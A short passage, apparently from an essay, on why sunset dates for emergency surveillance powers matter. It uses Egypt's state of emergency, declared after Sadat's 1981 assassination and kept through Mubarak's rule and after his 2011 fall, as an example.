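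If a successor keeps the surveillance system for an emergency, it matters a great deal when the system must be switched off and who has the power to enforce that date. After President Sadat was assassinated in 1981, Egypt declared a state of emergency that let the police detain people without charge. It lasted throughout Hosni Mubarak's rule. When protesters brought Mubarak down in February 2011, the generals who replaced him kept it in force for another fifteen months.
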